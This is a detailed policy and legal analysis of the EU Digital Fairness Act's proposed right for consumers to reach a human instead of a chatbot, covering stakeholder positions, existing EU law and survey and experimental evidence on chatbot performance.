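| Finnish Consumer Ombudsman | A way to contest decisions and contact whoever is accountable | Complaints and redress |

ECC-Net makes the broadest demand. It wants customers always to be able to reach a person, which would cover even a simple question about opening hours. But in the same passage it says that nobody should lack human support "when needed", without specifying who decides when it is needed.

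DECO focuses on decisions with serious consequences and would limit automated contracting in health, housing, energy, insurance and telecommunications. This would help someone whose insurance application an algorithm has rejected, but not someone looking for a lost parcel. DECO's right to refuse companies that rely only on AI would also help customers little if every insurer did so, because they would have no alternative. The Finnish Consumer Ombudsman does not demand a human contact, so a complaints office that used software but took responsibility for its answers might satisfy the Ombudsman's principles.

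The supporters' arguments also imply different channels. An older customer who can't use a chat window needs a telephone line, while a deaf customer needs text. Someone with a disputed refund may do best with email, which leaves a written record. Grossmann names no channel, and ECC-Net's "straightforward way" to reach a person could mean any of the three. A rule that let each company choose a single channel would leave out some of the people supporters want to help.

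Grossmann calls the planned right important progress. The text seems to offer less than ECC-Net demanded, because Markus's summary mentions neither a deadline nor a requirement that the support be effective. BEUC also wanted companies to have to prove compliance when a consumer presents signs of an unfair practice. That would matter a great deal for Article 25, since the company has the chat logs.

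Others who welcome parts of the act find it too weak. In *„Digital Fairness Act“ der EU*, a comment in taz the day after the proposal, Bergt (2026) considers the measures sensible but nowhere near sufficient. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the digital rights group EDRi, objects that the act leaves too much of the work to users. Katarina Barley, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament, makes the same objection to the rule on addictive features. None of these criticisms concerns the human-contact rule, but the one about users' work would apply to it. Customers would have to know about the right and insist on it, and those worst at dealing with chatbots may be the least likely to do either.

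Consumer organisations may not fight hardest for this part of the act. The right to a human is not among the 14 recommendations at the front of BEUC's 2025 paper. It is also missing from BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, a March 2026 checklist of seven priorities with the same title as the paper. The day before the proposal came out, BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) welcomed the act and criticised cancellation mazes, false "low stock" warnings and unclear ticket prices, but did not mention chatbots. Negotiators who need to make a concession could conclude that BEUC would object less to losing the human-contact rule than to losing the ban on dark patterns.

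## The case against a general rule and for narrower ones

Business associations set out most of their objections in October 2025, a year before there was a proposed text, in their replies to the Commission's consultation. The consultation questionnaire included a fairly modest option on human contact. *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), the reply from the European retail and wholesale association EuroCommerce, reproduces the wording as "a right to request to communicate with a person in case of a problem" with a contract.

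The associations that commented on the idea opposed a broader rule. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital fairness* (2025), from a Brussels association of technology companies, opposes a "right to human contact" in all chatbot interactions, and *A Digital Fairness Act* (2025), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, opposes a blanket requirement for human involvement in them. Hardly anyone wants an employee in every chat, but the objections are still worth testing because ECC-Net asked that customers always be able to reach a person, and Grossmann's version of the right comes close to that.

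Other associations barely touched the subject. EuroCommerce discussed AI shopping assistants in its space for comments on digital contracts, and *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment* (2025), from the internet industry association eco, doesn't mention chatbots. Customer service may be as low a priority for the act's critics as it is for BEUC.

### Existing law and its enforcement

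DIGITALEUROPE argues that the law already provides access to a human when the stakes are high, such as in consumer credit and in automated decisions with serious legal effects. Bitkom wants to see how the AI Act and data protection law work in practice before anyone discusses further requirements.

For everything else, the associations blame weak enforcement. EuroCommerce says authorities struggle most with sellers outside the EU. DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, wants guidelines and tougher action against those sellers instead of new duties. A web shop that ignores today's law would probably ignore Article 25 too, while competitors that obey the law would have to pay for staff. Alexandre de Streel of CERRE told ZDFheute, a German public broadcaster's news site, that many consumer authorities are short of money, staff and knowledge of AI, and he would strengthen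 them first.

But authorities can only enforce duties that exist, and the rules on credit applications and on automated decisions with legal effects don't help the buyer of a broken washing machine when a chatbot keeps sending her to an FAQ page. A specific duty might also suit an understaffed authority, because checking whether a website offers any route to a person is much quicker than proving a breach of the general ban on unfair practices. The two camps disagree little about enforcement. EuroCommerce points to a joint statement with BEUC and the employers' federation BusinessEurope on reviewing the CPC Regulation.

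The associations also question the evidence for the act. In March, industry groups wrote in a joint letter published by DIGITALEUROPE (2026) that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of its evaluations, had found this evidence insufficiently robust. They cited the Board's opinion on the Fitness Check from October 2024, which criticised the evaluation that produced the 44% figure, not the impact assessment that came with the proposal two years later.

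Public demand is also unclear. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission issues responses to Digital Fairness consultation* (2026) reports that only around 25% of respondents supported measures against misleading price practices and problematic subscription contracts. Human contact was in the same section of the questionnaire as subscriptions. By contrast, Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 8* (2025) reports that 65% of participants in the Fitness Check survey supported a right to request human interaction, particularly for complaints and inquiries. This survey is more relevant because it asked about the right itself, but people readily support a right when its cost isn't mentioned.

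### Small firms and higher prices

EuroCommerce counts 3.5 million retailers in the EU, 99% of them small or medium-sized, and says they can hardly keep track of changing legal requirements. Its point is about consumer law in general, but it applies especially to a duty that requires staff. A retailer with 2,000 requests a day can keep 100 employees busy, while a shop with three still needs someone to answer them, including during the owner's holiday. A chatbot lets that shop offer something like the service of a much larger rival. If the law required a person behind the chatbot, the owner might switch it off and go back to answering emails when there was time.

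Larger companies would probably pass the cost on to customers. Suppose a conversation with an employee costs €6 and one order in 50 leads to one. The retailer would then have to charge 12 cents more per order, even to customers who never ask for help. If the right encouraged more people to ask, and one order in ten led to a conversation, the increase would be 60 cents. Someone who books the cheapest flight has arguably accepted poor service in return for a low fare, and a general duty would take that choice away.

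Supporters would argue that 12 cents is a small price for protection against losing a €250 claim, and that passengers do not knowingly choose poor service. They could also reply that small firms may be able to comply simply by answering emails.

*Navigating the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), published by CCIA Europe, an association of computer, communications and internet companies, provides some evidence that customers punish bad companies without help from the law. In a survey of about 10,500 Europeans that CCIA Europe commissioned, 76% said they had unsubscribed from paid services they found deceptive, and 65% said they had left a negative review. Such reviews may warn other customers, but they don't get anyone a refund. The survey was also about deceptive practices, not companies that customers can't reach.

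### What a chatbot does better

Bitkom says that chatbots can help with simple problems around the clock, record a concern quickly and give customers as much time as they need. A customer who reads slowly or has to find a receipt doesn't keep an employee waiting. Chatbots built on language models can also switch languages, so a small hotel in Portugal could answer a Finnish guest in Finnish at two in the morning, which it couldn't afford to do with staff.

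DIGITALEUROPE concludes that a general right would impose "costs on businesses without demonstrable consumer benefit". It says well-designed systems can satisfy customers without direct human involvement, but gives no figures.

None of this requires the chatbot to be the only option. Bitkom itself writes that chatbots "must not replace traditional communication channels", and both associations say that companies in many cases already let users talk to a human. Article 25 would change little for those companies and would mainly affect the ones its supporters complain about.

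The associations could answer that even a company with excellent service would have to keep records and defend itself in borderline cases. DIGITALEUROPE makes this objection to a different idea, a reversed burden of proof, which it expects would force smaller firms to document every action that affects consumers. The objection is fair, but it is mostly an argument for a clear rule. A company can easily prove that a button leads to an employee, but it would find it much harder to prove that its support met ECC-Net's preferred standard of being "meaningful".

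### Results instead of tools

CCIA Europe wants the law to set objectives and let companies decide how to meet them. For example, the law would require cancelling to be as easy as subscribing, without prescribing a cancellation button. CCIA Europe also objects to a compulsory telephone number, because help functions inside an app can offer support at any hour and leave a record.

This is probably the opponents' best argument when applied to complaints. A passenger who complains wants her refund more than she wants to talk to someone. Under a duty to provide a person, a company could comply by running a call centre whose staff can only read from a script, but not by using an AI agent that pays valid claims within a minute and has no employee behind it. The argument also gets stronger as agents improve, and a law written with the chatbots of 2024 in mind could still apply in 2035.

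However, outsiders can't easily check results. A customer knows whether she reached a person, but she and the company disagree about whether it resolved her complaint properly. Supporters also want someone to be accountable for a refusal, and a fast payment system doesn't provide that when a payment is denied.

### The promise to simplify

The Commission has promised to cut bureaucracy, and eco argues that another layer of regulation could contradict that promise. On the day of the proposal, ZDFheute quoted Bitkom's managing director, Bernhard Rohleder, who fears that the act will burden companies without decisively improving consumer protection.

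Supporters may find a similar argument harder to dismiss when it comes from a consumer body. In *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Germany's Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs (SVRV) wants the act to close specific gaps and simplify existing law rather than merely add another layer of individual rules. It singles out gaps in influencer marketing, personalised prices and subscriptions, but not in customer service. When a commission set up by the German economy ministry called for a moratorium on EU digital legislation, however, the council disagreed and argued for supporting the act.

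One European rule can also be simpler than many national ones. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, defended the act as giving companies the same conditions throughout the EU. A study for Connect Europe (2025), which represents telecoms operators, lists fragmented national rules on customer service among the operators' burdens. Operators would gain if Article 25 replaced those rules, but customers in countries with stricter rules would lose protection. If Article 25 were added to the national rules instead, the complaint about another layer of regulation would be justified.

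### Narrower duties

Many of these objections lose force if the duty covers fewer cases. The consultation option was limited to problems with a contract, and CERRE suggested sparing small firms and cheap contracts. Each limit saves companies money by leaving somebody out:

| Limit | Who could still reach a person | Who might not |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a contract | A passenger whose flight is cancelled | A traveller with a question about wheelchairs before booking |
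| Complaints and cancellations | Someone disputing a phone bill | A widow who needs to transfer her husband's contract |
| High-stakes services | Someone whose health insurer rejects a claim | The buyer of a broken washing machine |
| Large firms | An airline's customers | A small web shop's customers |
| Cases the chatbot failed to solve | A customer stuck in a loop | A customer who believes a wrong answer |

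Limiting the right to complaints and cancellations would leave software to handle simple questions, such as those about opening hours, but at first contact the chatbot would have to decide what counts as a complaint. That is difficult because "Where is my parcel?" can be a question or the start of a dispute. If customers could decide for themselves by pressing a button marked "complaint", the limit would keep out very few of them.

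The argument for covering only high-stakes services is that staff time is scarce and a wrongly rejected health insurance claim does far more damage than a lost parcel. The EU has already legislated this way for financial services. The Finnish Consumer Ombudsman prefers general rules and sees a pressing need for them as customer service becomes more automated. Small losses can also add up, as when a company wrongly keeps €20 from each of a million customers and gains €20 million.

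Limiting the duty to larger firms would spare the smaller ones, which would find it hardest to meet, and eco asks in general terms for rules that don't place undue burdens on small and medium-sized businesses. But exempting all such businesses would exclude 99% of retailers by EuroCommerce's count, though a much smaller share of purchases. Customers would often not know whether a web shop was large enough to be covered by the duty. Lawmakers could instead give small firms more time, for example by letting them answer by email within three working days. That would allow for an owner's short holiday without removing the right.

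Lawmakers could also reserve the right for vulnerable customers. But CCIA Europe, commenting on wider definitions of vulnerability, warns that companies would have to process more data, some of it sensitive, to identify such customers. BEUC rejects the distinction for different reasons, so this limit has little appeal for either side.

Limiting the right to cases the chatbot has failed to solve comes closest to Article 25 as Markus describes it. This limit rewards companies whose software works, because fewer of their customers need staff. The law could set a fixed trigger, such as ten minutes without a solution, to stop companies from deciding for themselves what counts as failure. Companies might then design their chatbots around the trigger. Letting the customer say that the chatbot has failed would be simpler and harder to evade.

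A more radical alternative would drop the right to reach a human and instead require companies to solve a customer's problem within a set time, such as ten days from the report, by any means they chose. CCIA Europe's paper doesn't propose this, but it fits the principle that the law should regulate results. Companies with good AI agents would save on staff, and authorities could check compliance from the dates.

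The weak point is the word "solution". The law can't require companies to grant every claim, so a reasoned refusal would have to count as a solution, and software can send one in a second. Ten days is also too long for someone stranded at an airport tonight. The idea would work better combined with a right to a person. Companies could use software to settle claims in any way they chose, but an employee with the authority to change the result would have to review any claim the software refused or left open past the deadline. The number of staff a company needed would then depend largely on how often its software refused claims.

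### Three questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether customers deserve a human even when software would serve them equally well. Most of the rest depends on three factual questions.

Inside Privacy reports that EU law has no cross-sector right to reach a human, but also that chatbots cannot be a company's only contact channel. Article 25 would mostly repeat existing law if the other channel has to lead to a person who answers, but it would fill a real gap if a postal address is enough.

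In a Bitkom survey, 50% of people who had used chatbots for customer service were satisfied with them, compared with 72% of those who had booked a callback. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people may use the two for different problems. A customer can also be satisfied with a polite chatbot that talked her out of a valid claim, or annoyed by one through which she got her full payment. How many valid claims succeed with each is therefore a better measure of whether chatbots fail customers more often than people do.

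It is unclear whether a duty to provide a person would work at a bearable cost. Neither the Commission's published estimates nor the associations' papers give a figure for its cost. Similar laws in other countries could show whether customers reached staff sooner or just joined a longer queue, and how much companies spent on complying.

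## Whether existing law already guarantees contact with a person

Since May 2022, EU law has required most companies that sell to consumers online or by telephone to give them a postal address, a telephone number and an email address. But no general rule requires a person to answer the calls or read the emails. The rules on human involvement apply to particular sectors or decisions, and hardly any would help a passenger whose flight is cancelled.

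### A telephone number and an email address

Article 6(1)(c) of the Consumer Rights Directive (CRD), *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), imposes the broadest duty. It covers contracts made at a distance, which include nearly all online purchases, and contracts made away from business premises, such as on the consumer's doorstep. Before the consumer is bound, the trader must provide its address, telephone number and email address. If it offers other online channels that let the consumer keep a dated record of the correspondence, it must give details of those too. All these channels must "enable the consumer to contact the trader quickly and communicate with him efficiently".

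Some commentary still describes an older, weaker duty that required traders to give a telephone number, fax number and email address only "where available". *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?*, an October 2026 post by Unless, a Dutch company that sells support software, quotes those words and concludes that a trader doesn't have to set up a telephone line or an email address. That was correct until 28 May 2022, when an amendment from November 2019 began to apply.

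Even the new wording doesn't specify who or what must answer. Suppose a web shop's telephone number leads to a voice bot, and a language model answers its emails. The shop has provided both channels, so whether it complies depends on the words "quickly" and "efficiently". A customer with a broken washing machine has arguably communicated efficiently with the shop if the bot can find her order and book a technician. If the bot can only read out the FAQ page, she hasn't, and the shop would have to improve the bot or put an employee on the line.

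The directive therefore sets a performance standard, which a company can meet with staff or software. Customers get access to a person only indirectly, when the software doesn't meet that standard, and that will happen less often as the software improves.

A consumer organisation could argue that the directive already requires contact with a human. Customers must be able to communicate with the "trader", defined as a natural or legal person acting directly or through "any other person" on its behalf, and software is not a person. But a court would probably want clearer wording before ordering a company to hire staff, because companies have sent automatic order confirmations for decades and these are generally accepted as coming from the trader.

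Under Article 6(5) of the Consumer Rights Directive, the contact details a trader gives before a sale become part of the contract, and the trader can't change them without the consumer's express agreement. A shop would therefore have trouble defending a decision to disconnect its telephone line a month after selling a washing machine. The trader also has to prove that it met the information requirements. But the directive does not oblige traders to offer customer support. They must tell consumers about after-sales assistance only "where applicable", meaning if they provide any.

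For purchases in a physical shop, Article 5 requires the trader to provide a telephone number but sets no standard for how well it must work. This gap matters less there, since the customer can usually go back and speak to someone.

The directive's contact rules also exclude many types of contract, such as those for healthcare, gambling, home rentals, package holidays and passenger transport. The EU's main rule on contact details therefore doesn't cover Grossmann's example of the human-contact rule, a passenger with a cancelled flight. Only a few of the directive's provisions apply to the passenger's ticket, including the ban on charging more than the basic rate for calls about a contract.

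### What is left of the Amazon judgment

The leading case on Article 6(1)(c) is older than the new wording. In August 2014, amazon.de customers who clicked "Contact us" before ordering could choose between email, chat and telephone. If they chose telephone, they could enter their own number and wait for a call. A further link led to Amazon's general helpline numbers and a recommendation to use the callback instead.

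The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) sued Amazon, arguing that it did not give its telephone number clearly enough and gave no fax number. After the vzbv lost in two courts in Cologne, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the directive. German law required every distance seller to give a telephone number, while the directive then required one only "where available".

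In *Amazon EU* (2019), the Court of Justice of the EU held that member states could not require traders to provide a telephone number in all cases. Traders did not have to set up a telephone line, fax line or email address for consumers, and had to disclose only those they already used with them. The court considered an unconditional duty disproportionate, especially for small firms that sell online to keep their costs down. But every trader had to offer all consumers a way to make contact quickly and communicate efficiently, which could be a chat, a callback or an online form that leads to a written reply.

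Less than five months later, the European Parliament and Council removed the words "where available" and the reference to fax numbers. The directive now requires a telephone number, as German law had, and an email address, so the part of the judgment that let traders do without a telephone number is obsolete. Traders can still offer chats and callbacks, but only in addition to these. The judges also held that a number isn't unclear merely because customers need several clicks to find it. That probably still holds for online sellers, because the duty to provide information "in a clear and comprehensible manner" has not changed.

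The requirement of quick and efficient contact also survives, and it now applies to each of the listed channels. A chat window counts among them only if it lets customers keep a record, so a shop could argue that a chatbot without transcripts doesn't have to meet the standard. Its telephone line and email address would still have to.

The judges required a means of communication that works, but none of the German court's questions was about whether a person had to answer. Inside Privacy cites the judgment but goes further than the judges did, concluding that chatbots "cannot replace mandatory human contact options".

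Two points in the judgment would help a customer stuck with a bad chatbot. First, the court calls quick and efficient contact "of fundamental importance" for consumers' rights, particularly the right to withdraw from a contract. This is close to ECC-Net's argument that other rights depend on being able to reach the trader. Second, the court requires a channel for "all consumers" and refers to the needs of people who are vulnerable because of age or infirmity. An 85-year-old could argue that a channel only confident users can operate does not meet that standard.

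The German requirement failed because the CRD generally bars member states from setting stricter or weaker rules in the area it covers. A company could raise the same objection to a national law on human contact, such as Spain's. The government could reply that a duty to staff a telephone line is different from a duty to inform people about it, and that Article 6(8) allows additional information duties under the e-Commerce and Services Directives.

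### What an airline passenger can rely on

The e-Commerce Directive of 2000 applies to an airline that sells tickets on its website. Article 5 requires online businesses to keep their contact details permanently accessible. These details must include an email address and let customers reach the business rapidly and communicate with it directly and effectively.

In 2008, in a case about a car insurer that sold only online (C-298/07), the Court of Justice held that a company must offer customers another channel besides an email address. This can be an online form that the company answers by email. Customers can insist on a non-electronic channel, such as a telephone, only if they have already contacted the company online and then lose internet access. That might cover a passenger stranded abroad without mobile data, but it would not cover someone claiming compensation from home. Neither the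 article nor the judgment requires the replies to come from a person.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) also covers airlines. Courts and authorities deciding whether a practice is aggressive must consider any "onerous or disproportionate non-contractual barriers" that a trader puts in the way of consumers' contractual rights. An endless chatbot loop fits that description well, but the passenger would still have to show that it was likely to affect the average consumer's decisions. The airline could also remove the barrier without providing a person, by programming the chatbot to accept claims.

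### Financial services

The closest existing equivalent to Article 25 of the DFA is in Directive 2023/2673, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2011/83/EU* (2023). It added a chapter to the CRD on financial services sold at a distance, which member states have had to apply since 19 June 2026. Under the new Article 16d(3), consumers who use a trader's online tools have a right "to request and to obtain human intervention". The European Parliament gives chatbots and robo-advice (automated financial advice) as examples of such tools.

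Consumers can reach a person on request before entering the contract, but afterwards only "in justified cases". Recital 40, in the directive's explanatory introduction, gives three examples of such cases: renewing a contract, major difficulties for the consumer, and needing the terms explained further. It adds that the request must not place an undue burden on the trader.

The right is stronger before the purchase than after it because Article 16d, which is about "adequate explanations", is meant to ensure that people understand a financial product before they buy it. A bank could therefore argue that its employee only has to explain why the software rejected a complaint, not reconsider it.

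Directive 2023/2673 settles several points on which Markus's summary of Article 25 gives no detail. The employee must use the same language as the information the consumer received before the contract, and the trader must prove that it complied. According to the recital, help before the contract should be free and available during the trader's business hours. DFA negotiators could copy these details, but they would have to add a deadline and a channel, because the directive specifies neither.

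Its scope is also much narrower than "financial services" suggests. Where another EU law on a service already has rules on explanations, only those rules apply. Recital 20 names the laws on mortgages, investments and insurance distribution, so the right to human intervention generally doesn't cover these products. It probably does cover someone who opens an ordinary savings account online. *EU Distance Marketing Directive Transposed into Irish Law*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, calls the result a "safety net" for products without rules of their own.

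Consumer credit has separate rules. According to Freshfields, the revised Consumer Credit Directive gives people a right to human intervention when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether they can afford a loan. Member states have had to apply that directive since 20 November 2026. DIGITALEUROPE was therefore right that the law already provides access to a person in consumer credit, but the law doesn't do so for every high-stakes service. Someone buying health insurance through a chatbot, for example, has no such right under either directive.

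Directive 2023/2673 also reduces the need to reach a person in ordinary online shopping. Since June 2026, traders that conclude contracts through a website or app have had to provide a withdrawal function, in practice a button, wherever consumers have a right of withdrawal. The button doesn't help once the withdrawal period has ended, for example when a customer's shoes fall apart in the third month or a customer wants to leave a gym after half a year.

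### The Irish "right to talk to a human"

Ireland's version of these rules attracted unusual attention. On 3 July 2026, Wilson reported for the radio station Newstalk that "shoppers" would soon have a right to speak to someone by phone instead of a chatbot, and mentioned online retailers. The Meath Chronicle's *New law gives consumers right to speak to human instead of chatbot* (2026) described a right for people buying "a product or service over the phone".

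The law is much narrower than either report suggests. It transposes Directive 2023/2673 and covers only financial services sold at a distance, so someone who buys a washing machine online gains no right under it to speak to a person. Finance minister Simon Harris, quoted in the Meath Chronicle, was talking about people who buy financial products and services online. The Irish Examiner's *You now have a new legal right to speak to a human* and the Law Society of Ireland's *Stronger protection comes in for financial-product purchases* (2026) described the scope correctly.

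The directive also doesn't require companies to offer contact by telephone, contrary to the reports. The right applies when a company uses online tools, and the directive doesn't specify how the employee must communicate, so a live chat with an employee could be enough.

According to William Fry, the minister signed the regulations on 30 June, 11 days after they should have taken effect. The newspapers reported the signing on 3 July. The Competition and Consumer Protection Commission and the Central Bank of Ireland can both prosecute companies that break the regulations. Ireland chose not to specify how, or how extensively, companies must explain their products.

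William Fry also lists foreign exchange services, certain investment funds and short travel insurance as outside the scope of the Irish regulations. The directive exempts such products from the right of withdrawal, which is separate from the right to human intervention. Customers who buy them may have to check the Irish text to find out whether they can ask for a person.

### Online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to a general right, but only for "intermediary services", which include marketplaces, social networks and other services that store or transmit what their users provide. Article 12 requires them to have a point of contact through which users can communicate with them "directly and rapidly". Users must be able to choose the means of communication, which "shall not solely rely on automated tools". *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online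 environment*, Prighter's reproduction of the act's third chapter, places the article in the section for all providers of such services, so small ones aren't exempt.

A marketplace that offered its users only a chatbot would therefore break the law today. But the duty covers only contact with the marketplace itself. If a parcel from an independent seller goes missing, the buyer can insist on a channel at the marketplace that isn't fully automated, but an employee there may refer her to the seller. Under the CRD, the seller only has to give her the telephone number and email address. When the marketplace sells its own stock, it has the same duties as an ordinary shop for that purchase.

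Article 20 covers internal complaints about how an online platform has moderated content or restricted an account. As Freshfields explains, platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, not solely by automated means. This would help someone whose account a marketplace has suspended, but not someone with a defective product. It also doesn't entitle users to a conversation, since staff could supervise the decision without contacting them.

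### Decisions made by software alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in every sector. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their data if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

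This is stronger than the human-contact rule as Markus describes it, because the customer gets someone who can review the outcome. But it covers far fewer cases. Refusing credit is a standard example of a decision with a significant effect. An AI agent's refusal to refund €180 probably wouldn't affect most people significantly enough to qualify, and a chatbot that gives general information about refunds isn't making a decision.

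A company can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software suggests. The *AI & Transparency series* from Lexgo, a Belgian legal news service, says that human involvement has to be meaningful and that copying and pasting the AI's suggestion doesn't count.

The AI Act also requires human oversight of certain "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people's creditworthiness. An ordinary support chatbot usually isn't high-risk. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. Once they apply, they will require the organisation using the system to have somebody supervise it, but not to give customers a way to reach that person.

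### Being told that it is a machine

Article 50 of the AI Act gives people a right to know when they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that the article has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, an amendment to the act postponed only the duty to mark AI-generated content. That duty has applied since 2 December 2026 to systems that were on the market before August (European Commission, 2026).

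According to Lexgo, the disclosure duty covers voice assistants, telephone hotlines and email as well as chat windows. If an employee uses AI to draft replies but genuinely checks them, the customer is dealing with a person and the duty doesn't apply. The duty may also not apply to simple scripted bots, because the AI Act's definition of AI generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

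Article 50 does not require a company to offer an alternative to the AI. A web shop that answers every email with a language model complies if it says so in the first line. The disclosure does at least let customers know that the email address the shop has to give them leads to software.

### How large the gap is

The table shows what EU law guarantees today. National laws may go further where EU law lets them.

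| Situation | What the company owes | Is a person guaranteed? | At which stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most online purchases | Telephone number and email address that allow quick, efficient contact (CRD, Article 6) | No | Details before the contract, for use afterwards too |
| Purchases in a shop | Telephone number (CRD, Article 5) | No | Before the contract |
| Flights and other travel booked online | Email address and another effective channel (e-Commerce Directive, Article 5) | No | At any time |
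| Savings accounts and other financial products without their own rules on explanations | Human intervention on request (Directive 2023/2673) | Yes | Before the contract, later in justified cases |
| Mortgages, investments and insurance | Explanations under separate laws | Not by Directive 2023/2673 | Before the contract |
| Consumer credit | Human intervention (Consumer Credit Directive) | Yes, if the credit check is automated | During the credit check |
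| Marketplaces and social networks | Contact that isn't solely automated (DSA, Article 12) | Yes, at the platform but not at the seller | At any time |
| Complaints about a platform's moderation | Supervision by qualified staff (DSA, Article 20) | Yes, but not as a contact | When the platform decides the complaint |
| Significant decisions by software alone | Human intervention (GDPR, Article 22) | Yes, with narrow exceptions | After the decision |
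| Dealing with an AI chatbot | Disclosure (AI Act, Article 50) | No | At the first interaction |

Existing law therefore leaves the gap that the Fitness Check identified, and it affects most of what people buy. Buyers of electrical goods, clothes, phone contracts, gym memberships and streaming subscriptions have a right to contact details but not to reach a person. The gap is widest for flights and train tickets, because even the CRD's duty to provide a telephone number does not apply to them. It is narrowest for consumer credit and the few financial products that Directive 2023/2673 fully covers.

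This only partly supports the business associations' view that the EU should enforce existing law first. If a web shop hides its telephone number or never answers its emails, authorities can already act. But if a competent voice bot always answers the shop's telephone, the shop may not be breaking the law. The 44% of consumers who said in the Fitness Check survey that they had struggled to get past chatbots probably include people in both situations, and the survey doesn't show how many were in each.

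As more companies let AI agents answer their calls and emails, a right to a telephone number will become a less reliable way to reach a person. In 2025, Freshfields advised companies not to assume they could automate all their customer service. For most purchases, Freshfields was predicting future law rather than describing current law.

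## How well chatbots serve customers compared with people

A right to reach a person helps customers only if the person does more for them than a chatbot would. An airline could test this by randomly assigning passengers with valid claims to a chatbot or an employee and counting how many in each group get their money. Companies rarely publish such comparisons. They are more likely to publish a deflection rate, the share of enquiries that never reach an employee, which can be high even when valid claims go unpaid.

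Customers may prefer people even where software solves just as many problems. They may also do best with software that passes difficult cases to a person. These are separate questions, but both sides in the debate tend to answer one with evidence about another.

### Why deflection is not resolution

In this invented example, two airlines use the same chatbot, and 1,000 customers with valid requests contact each airline. At both airlines, the chatbot solves 500 requests and gives 100 customers a wrong answer that they believe. Airline A makes it hard for the other 400 to reach staff, while airline B shows them a button to do so.

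| | Airline A | Airline B |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot solves the problem | 500 | 500 |
| Customer believes a wrong answer | 100 | 100 |
| Customer gives up | 250 | 50 |
| Customer reaches staff | 150 | 350 |
| Staff solve the problem | 135 | 315 |
| **Deflection rate** | **85%** | **65%** |
| **Problems solved in total** | **635** | **815** |

Airline A has a better deflection rate than airline B and pays for 200 fewer conversations with staff, but its software is no better and it leaves 180 more customers without a solution.

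Repeat contacts are a more useful measure, because customers with an unsolved problem often come back. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed 680,676 customer service chats at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba and found that 43% led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. Employees had handled nearly all of those chats, so they leave many problems unsolved too. But a low rate of repeat contacts can also mean that customers gave up. An airline could find out whether they had by checking its own records for valid claims that it never paid.

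### What customers prefer

Most customers would rather deal with a person. Bitkom's *Kundenservice beim Online-Shopping* (2025) reports on a representative survey of German internet users from early 2025, including 978 online shoppers. When an order goes wrong, 62% of the shoppers want a person they can reach quickly and 36% want a chatbot (they could choose more than one answer). Satisfaction was 86% among those who had dealt with a person, 60% for FAQ pages and 50% for chatbots. In a British survey for the review site Trustpilot, described in *Almost Half of Consumers have Suffered Poor Service over last year*, 61% preferred a human being to a chatbot.

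People can want a human to be available without wanting to talk to one every time. In a survey of 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, the consulting firm Gartner (2026) found that 87% considered it essential for companies using generative AI to offer a human agent, while 50% said dealing with a company was easier when it used such AI. The sample included business customers, so the results don't measure the views of consumers alone, or of European consumers in particular.

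Customers don't seem to object to AI itself. Gartner (2026) reported in a July release that customers in the same survey were about three times more likely to use outside AI tools than a company's own chatbot to resolve a service issue. The outside tools may be better, or customers may trust software more when it doesn't belong to the company they have a dispute with.

Gartner (2026) reported in September that only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a negative experience. Some of today's dislike of chatbots may therefore come from experiences with those of a few years ago, and companies that have since bought better software may wait a long time for customers to notice.

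People behave differently when they know they are talking to software. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a 2019 field experiment in which undisclosed chatbots sold loan renewals as successfully as proficient employees. When the company disclosed the chatbot before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80%. The software was the same, so the fall reflects customers' opinion of chatbots rather than this one's ability. EU law now requires that disclosure, so even a competent chatbot may get a poor reception in Europe.

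Other figures are harder to interpret. *People 'Hate' AI Customer Service Chatbots* (Small, 2026) cites a report by the survey company Qualtrics in which nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit, four times the rate for AI use in general. That is a poor result, but about four in five did not report a complete failure. In Germany, the magazine WirtschaftsWoche (2026) has consumers grade nearly 700 companies each year on a scale where 1 is best. The top company's grade worsened from 1.90 in 2017 to 2.26 in 2026. The magazine connects the decline with bots, but the grades also cover hotlines, emails and contact forms, which may have got worse for other reasons.

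None of these surveys records how often customers tried and failed to reach a person. For Europe, the 44% from the Fitness Check is still the most relevant figure.

### Whether people solve more problems

The Alibaba study is the strongest evidence because it was a randomised experiment with real customers. In August 2024, the company assigned 647 customer service workers on its shopping platform Taobao to two groups. One group of 345 workers handled all their chats themselves. The other 302 workers supervised an AI agent that took the standard cases and could carry out service tasks, and they continued to handle the rest. A worker was responsible for each of the agent's chats and could take over at any time.

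In the standard cases, chats became 16.8% shorter in the group with the AI agent. Repeat contacts, the study's measure of resolution, did not change by a measurable amount, so by that measure the AI agent and its supervisors together did about as well as people alone. However, customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

The other cases, which did not involve the software, went slightly better than before. Ratings rose by 0.09 points and chats became 1.8% shorter, apparently because workers could give them more attention. This supports the business associations' view that automation can improve service, although only for customers who still get a person.

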